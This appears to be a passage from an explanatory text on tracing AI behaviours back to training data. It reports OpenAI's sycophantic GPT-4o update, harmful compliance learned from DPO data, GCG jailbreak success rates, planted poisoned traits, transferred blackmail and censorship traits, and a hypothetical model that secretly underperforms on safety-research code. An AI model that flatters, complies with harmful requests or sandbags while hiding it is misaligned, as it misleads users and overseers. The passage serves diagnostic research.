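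The twin formula can also overestimate the additive share when applied to models. A researcher could compare models that share a whole recipe with models that share half of it, double the difference in correlation, and get 0.7 when the additive share is 0.4. Comparing models whose recipes overlap only slightly more or less than chance avoids most of this error. But the correlations are then small, so the estimate needs many pairs of models.

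The yeast and human results also show that an additive prediction can be accurate even when the underlying mechanisms interact. A datamodel's accuracy in predicting toxicity is therefore only weak evidence that filtering works independently of safety training.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Geneticists studying people have to work with whatever combinations of variants their populations contain. Developers can train almost any recipe their budget allows, including combinations that nobody would release. They can therefore test whether two interventions interact by running a factorial experiment, instead of inferring the answer from the resemblance between models. Much of the missing heritability debate was about errors in that kind of inference.

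The number of causes is also very different. Human traits can depend on thousands of variants, most with tiny effects and many of them rare. A developer might compare five interventions, each present in half of the runs. The argument of Hill and colleagues depends on frequencies near 0 or 1, so it gives this developer no reason to expect additive effects to dominate. Each intervention may also be strong enough to change how the others work. The genetic case is closer to attribution to individual documents, where the sources are numerous and most have little effect. Even there, redundant documents can behave like the 100 interchangeable genes in the example where additivity failed.

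People tend to have partners who resemble them in height and education, which creates correlations between genetic variants and complicates estimates of heritability. A developer can avoid similar correlations between training interventions by assigning them at random. These correlations would return in a survey of models that companies have already released, because a company that filters its data carefully probably also invests in safety training, and its models share code, data and staff. An analyst using such a survey could easily attribute the effects of the company's other practices to the filter.

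## Tracing an unwanted behaviour in a large model

Developers often discover an unwanted behaviour only after combining the changes that might have caused it. They then have to identify the possible causes and retrain the model without them to find out which ones matter.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a sycophantic new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

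The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

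A formula in Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), *Anatomy of Post-Training*, helps explain how changes that look harmless alone could do this together. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal solution is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives reply y to prompt x, r is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward is a sum of several signals, each signal adds its own term to the log-probability of a reply.

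In a hypothetical example, a model chooses between an honest reply and a flattering one, and each of two new reward signals adds 5 to the log-odds of flattery.

| Reward signals | Log-odds of flattery | Flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | −8 | 0.03% |
| Primary and either new signal | −3 | 4.7% |
| Primary and both new signals | +2 | 88% |

The effects add exactly in log-odds, but the interaction contrast in the rate of flattery is about 79 percentage points. Testing either new signal alone would show a small rise in flattery, which a general quality test could easily miss.

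OpenAI's tests did not catch the updated model's sycophancy. Automated evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the other results. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, so even careful tests of each change would not have measured it.

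OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it is not based on a measured interaction between the changes. The company calls it an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". Restoring the old version removed all the changes at once, which implicates the update but not any particular part of it. The account gives no sycophancy rates for models with only some of the changes, so one change could have caused most of the rise. With three changes, settling the question would require testing eight models for sycophancy, one for each combination of changes. OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process after the rollback.

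### Predicting what preference data will teach

Outside researchers can run this kind of comparison only if they have the training data and the intermediate models. Ai2, the research institute that develops the Olmo models, publishes both. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, used them in an investigation it published in June 2026, which Ai2 described in September. The investigation mainly examined Dolci, a set of about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers that Ai2 used to train Olmo 3.

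Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* predicts what a model will learn from DPO before training begins. The researchers run both answers in each preference pair through the model and use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many simpler features, to identify the concepts in each answer. A statistical test then finds the concepts that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. Goodfire predicts that DPO will amplify the concepts more common in preferred answers and suppress those more common in rejected ones. These predictions matched what models learned with an R² of 0.9.

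An accurate prediction does not by itself identify a cause. If preferred answers are both longer and more flattering, length and flattery will both predict the change in the model, even if raters cared only about length. To find out what the model learned from the data, the researchers also had to change the training and measure the result.

They found four unwanted effects of DPO. Models became more willing to answer harmful requests presented as fiction or as hypothetical questions. On sensitive topics, they supplied many more links, almost all of them invented. They praised users who asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics, although general tests of sycophancy showed almost no change. The models also wrote enthusiastic stories about characters in a pond whose flatulence kills the fish. Dolci contains a cluster of pairs in which the preferred answer tells such a story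 and the rejected answer declines. Probably no one would have written a test for this behaviour in advance.

Bhalla and colleagues describe four ways to stop a model from learning such a concept. *Filtering* removes the relevant pairs or tokens. Inoculation prompting, described earlier, asks for the behaviour in the training prompt. Activation steering pushes the model towards the behaviour during training, which leaves it less to learn. *Reward shaping* subtracts a score for the concept from the reward:

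r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λs(x, y),

where s measures how strongly reply y expresses the concept and λ sets the size of the correction.

These fixes are based on modelling the reward as a sum of separate terms for each concept. Bhalla and colleagues justify this by assuming that the rewarded behaviours are statistically independent. But if flattering answers in the data also tend to be more helpful, subtracting a score for flattery will remove some of the reward for helpfulness.

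To test the fixes on a known cause, they planted traits in Llama-3.1-8B. They rewrote the fine-tuning answers for 5% of prompts, then made new preference pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts, with the trait only in the preferred answer. One trait, mentioning goblins, appeared in about half of the model's replies, even in unrelated contexts. The fixes substantially reduced the planted traits compared with ordinary DPO on the same data. Filtering individual tokens was less reliable for diffuse traits, presumably because no small set of words carries a trait such as cheerfulness.

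Results were less consistent for the behaviours that nobody had planted. Goodfire restored refusals of harmful requests, with gains in general performance similar to those from ordinary DPO on the unedited data. The fixes only partly reduced the invented links and did not fully remove the sycophancy about physics. Other pairs may have taught the same behaviour, or the fixes may have left some of the signal in the flagged pairs, but these results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

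### Removing the flagged data and retraining

A related study, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced a problem in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Ai2 model, and tested removal against a random control. The model refused certain harmful requests that included a formatting instruction before DPO, but often complied afterwards. One such request was for a false message about a competitor in no more than 50 words. Without the formatting instruction, both versions refused, so a test with plain requests would have found no effect of DPO.

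For each of 150 prompts on which the two versions differed, the researchers subtracted the activations for the earlier version's reply from those for the later version's reply. They averaged these differences into one direction. They then made the same subtraction for the preferred and rejected answers in each of 378,000 training pairs and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched that direction. The highest-ranked pairs mostly rewarded compliance with harmful or explicit requests.

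Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO from the same checkpoint lowered the rate of harmful replies by 63%. It did not reduce scores in mathematics or instruction following, or make the model refuse more harmless requests. The researchers compared this with training on all the data, removing the same number of pairs at random, and removing pairs ranked by a language-model judge or a gradient method. The judge and gradient rankings were less effective for removing 30,000 pairs, although they did better for the smallest removals.

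Keeping the 30,000 pairs but swapping their preferred and rejected answers lowered the harmful rate by 78%. Twenty language models had generated the dataset's answers, and leaving out data from the four most problematic models lowered the rate by 84%. The interventions overlap, so these percentages should not be added together or read as shares of responsibility.

Swapping also measures something different from removal. At the start of DPO, a swapped pair pushes the weights in exactly the opposite direction, so swapping both removes the original training signal and adds its reverse. If effects on the harmful rate were additive, swapping would have lowered the rate by an impossible 126%, twice the 63% from removal. The removal figure is therefore the better estimate of what those pairs contributed, given the rest of the data.

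The training data can also look harmless. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied Tulu 3, a set of 939,343 supervised fine-tuning examples. They calculated each example's gradient in a small model and compared it with the gradients of 43,469 unsafe answers. An example scored highly if training on it would move the weights in much the same direction as training on unsafe answers.

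They needed only a ranking, so they left out the curvature correction that influence functions use. They also calculated gradients for only the last four blocks of the network. These shortcuts let them score the whole dataset in about an hour on eight GPUs.

Reddy and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 20% and fine-tuned four models, with three seeds per recipe. They then attacked the models with GCG, an automated search for text that, when appended to a harmful request, makes a model comply. The table gives the attack's success rate in per cent.

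| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Judge's worst 20% removed | Gradient method's top 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

Comparing the gradient method with random removal changes its estimated effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gradient method lowered the rate by 4.7 points and random removal by 2.0, so only about 2.7 points reflect the choice of examples. In Qwen, random removal raised the rate, and the results of the two removals differ by 15 points. The gradient method also gave the lowest success rates for a second attack, which leads up to a harmful request over several turns, but those differences were smaller.

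On a test of harmless requests that can look harmful, the filtered models' refusal rates stayed within four points of those of the models trained on all the data, so the filtered models did not become safer simply by refusing everything. An earlier gradient method did about as well as the judge in most cases, so some details of the scoring probably matter.

This is good evidence that the removed examples, as a group, made the models easier to attack. It is much weaker evidence about any particular example, because the group contained almost 188,000 of them. Some may have protected the models, since the filter removed about 40% of two subsets related to jailbreaks and harmful requests, including at least one plain refusal to help with something illegal.

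Reddy and colleagues looked for patterns in what the filter removed. In one mathematics subset, examples with Python error messages were 1.71 times as common among the removed examples as among the rest. Word problems solved by simple arithmetic also stood out. They describe these patterns as suggestive and propose removing only the examples with Python errors, then retraining, to test directly whether attacks succeed less often.

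They also checked whether gradients could link insecure code to the misaligned answers it causes on other topics. In pairs of one insecure and one secure code example, the insecure one scored higher 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance. The test shows similarity between gradients, not the effect of the examples, because they did not remove any data.

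### When researchers unlearn data instead of retraining

Retraining is less practical when the suspect data come from pretraining. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study of capability provenance, or which training data support an ability. Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty sampled 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining data, covering 576 categories of topic and format. They used influence functions to estimate how each document affected answers on four benchmarks, then combined the estimates within each category.

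Scores on SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, depended unusually heavily on literature, customer support and other writing about people. Scores on social science questions depended more on technical and explanatory text, a pattern closer to that for natural science questions.

To check the scores, Matlin and Chakraborty made Olmo 3 unlearn the most influential documents in the literature category. The model's SocialIQA score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. This is a good control for testing the ranking of documents within literature, but testing whether literature matters more than other categories would require unlearning comparable amounts of, say, technical documentation. Unlearning influential documents might also do more damage to the model overall, so the other three benchmarks are a useful second control.

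Unlearning only approximates retraining, and *GUDA* (2026) measured how closely for image generators. The test was to identify which group of training images most affected a generated image. The best unlearning method gave the same answer as retraining 72.7% of the time and another did so 61.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Unlearning took less than a hundredth of the training steps, so it is a sensible way to screen candidate groups. But even the best method's answer differed from retraining's in more than a quarter of cases, so it is not enough to settle a dispute about a particular group.

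### Attribution decay

Sometimes a careful search cannot trace a behaviour to any one part of the training data, because leaving out any single part changes almost nothing. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, studied this in diffusion models, which learn to generate images by reconstructing corrupted ones. They asked how a generated image would have differed without each training image in turn. The obvious method would be to retrain the model once for each of the 162,770 training images, leaving that image out.

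They avoided this by building each generator as an *ensemble*, a set of smaller models that train separately and combine their outputs. *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023) explains how to divide the data so that, for every image, some of the smaller models never trained on it but together trained on all the others. Switching off the models that trained on the image removes its influence completely.

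For example, four models are enough for six images. Give each image to a different pair of models:

| Image | Models that train on it | Models left after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| C | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |
| D | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |
| E | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |
| F | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |

Switching off models 1 and 2 removes image A. Every other image has trained at least one of models 3 and 4, so the remaining pair has seen B to F. The number of images that can be removed individually this way grows quickly with the number of models. Twenty models would be enough for 184,756 images if each image trained a different set of ten.

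Dai and Gifford generated an image y, then generated it again from the same random noise after each possible removal. They call the largest resulting change the *counterfactual radius*:

CR(y) = maxᵢ d(y, yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the image generated without unit i of the training data and d is a measure of distance. A unit could be a single image, all the images of one person or all the works of one artist.

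Across 24 ensembles trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, the average radius shrank as the training set grew. Dai and Gifford call this *attribution decay*. It appeared for all three kinds of unit and in generators that follow text prompts. To check that the ensembles were not causing the decay, they trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on handwritten digits, including one for every possible removal from each complete dataset. The radius again fell when the training set grew from 256 to 1,024 images.

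A single image is also a smaller share of a larger dataset, which could explain the decay by itself. To control for this, they divided the digits into 96 units in another test and removed one unit at a time, whatever the size of the training set, and the radius still shrank.

Very few images were completely unaffected by removal. In a version of the test with only black and white pixels, 14 of 3,731 generated images had a radius of exactly zero. For the others, "unattributable" means that no single removal made a large difference.

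Decay also makes it less reliable to attribute an output to the training images it resembles. Kaptur, a blog about visual technology, describes two examples from the paper. After training on 1,336 artworks, a generator produced an image that most resembled a painting attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing all of Campin's work changed the image substantially. With 50,000 artworks, another generated image most resembled a work by Thomas Jones, but removing all of his work left the image almost the same. In large datasets, removing the most similar training image usually had little effect.

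### Whether "no effect" means "not responsible"

MIT's *When AI art has no author* presents the conclusion that if no single removal changes the output, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one item. That is reasonable if the question is which item to single out, but the items can still be jointly responsible, as the earlier cases of overdetermination showed. Dai himself says in an interview with Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, that there would be no model if every artist withdrew their work.

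If removing some training data doesn't change a model's behaviour, the data may be irrelevant to that behaviour, or it may be redundant because other data has the same effect, among other possible explanations. Suppose 30 artists paint in a similar style, and the work of any five is enough for an image generator to learn it. Removing the work of one of the 30 leaves the output unchanged, and so does removing the work of an artist who paints nothing similar. Removing the work of all 30 together would distinguish the two cases.

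Dai and Gifford's test with 96 units did not remove similar digits together, because they assigned digits to units at random. Each time they removed a unit, the other 95 still contained many similar digits. According to Kaptur, Dai and Gifford conjecture that redundancy causes attribution decay, and that removing duplicates from a dataset might make outputs easier to attribute. Testing this conjecture would require removing increasingly large groups of similar images.

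The distinction has legal consequences. Kaptur reports that the paper treats unattributability as a possible defence against the claim that a generated image drew on a particular work. Dai told Yavuz it is ironic that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". Yavuz points out that a company could still be liable for how it trained the model, even if nobody can trace a particular output. A leave-one-out effect of zero is relevant to a claim about one work and one output, but it has little bearing on a claim over the whole collection.

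It is also uncertain whether the findings extend to commercial image generators. Kaptur notes that these generators train on around a billion images, far more than the largest set in the study, but still reproduce near-copies of training images about once in a million outputs. Those copies may remain attributable to training images.

### Traits spread across distillation data

In *distillation*, developers train a student model on answers from a teacher model. The student can pick up the teacher's unwanted traits as well as its abilities. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) cites experiments in which negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship transferred this way. Removing the documents that obviously displayed a trait did not always prevent the transfer, so a judge that reads each document may find nothing wrong with data that still pass on the trait.

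The researchers studied this problem with Phantom Transfer, an artificial test in which the trait is known. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary, describes the set-up and results. A teacher model was instructed to like, for example, Ronald Reagan, and then answered ordinary prompts. The researchers filtered out overt references, but the student model still learned the preference. Each of the 4,000 "poisoned" answers had a clean counterpart, so the researchers could swap one for the other without changing the amount of data.

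They compared four ways to choose which documents to swap: random choice; a language-model judge; MAGIC, described earlier; and SwapMagic, a new version of it that estimates the effect of a swap. The table shows how often the student mentioned the subject of its preference. When the student was trained on all the poisoned answers, the rate was 63%.

| Documents chosen by | 1% of poisoned answers made clean | 50% of clean answers made poisoned |
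|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 61% | 0% |
| Language-model judge | 54% | 5% |
| MAGIC | 37% | 9% |
| SwapMagic | 31% | 66% |

The trait was hard to see in the text, but its causes were spread unevenly across the answers. Replacing a well-chosen 1% of the answers halved the trait's rate, while replacing a random 1% barely changed it. But replacing an answer does more than remove it, because the clean answer can also teach the student something. Random replacements also reduced the trait somewhat, and Rosser and colleagues acknowledge that part of the benefit comes from adding clean data.

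The other column is hard to explain if each document contributes a fixed amount. If effects added, poisoning a random half of the data should have produced about half of the full rate, or 31%, but it produced 0%. The half chosen by SwapMagic produced 66%, slightly more than all the poisoned answers did, so adding the other half did not raise the rate. A steep threshold could explain the random result even if the documents' effects added in log-odds, so these results don't prove a deeper interaction between documents. They do show that a document's effect on the measured rate depends heavily on which others the student sees.

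These methods would be harder to use in a real investigation. They needed a lot of compute even with a 12-billion-parameter model, and the researchers describe the test as unrealistically favourable. A developer who notices an unexpected trait would rarely have a clean counterpart for every suspect document.

### When a behaviour grows during one training stage

Finding the stage at which a behaviour appeared does not identify its cause. Suppose a developer discovers that a model does worse work on coding tasks when the prompt presents them as safety research, and that the model does not disclose this. Checkpoints saved during training show that the gap in quality was small after supervised fine-tuning and grew during reinforcement learning.

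The developer then knows when the gap appeared but not what caused it. Reinforcement learning could have produced the gap by itself, or it could have amplified a slight reluctance left by fine-tuning, in which case the gap would depend on both stages. Comparing the model with an older one that has no gap cannot separate these possibilities if their training recipes differ in several ways. A more informative experiment would run the same reinforcement learning from different earlier checkpoints, then repeat it without selected groups of tasks.
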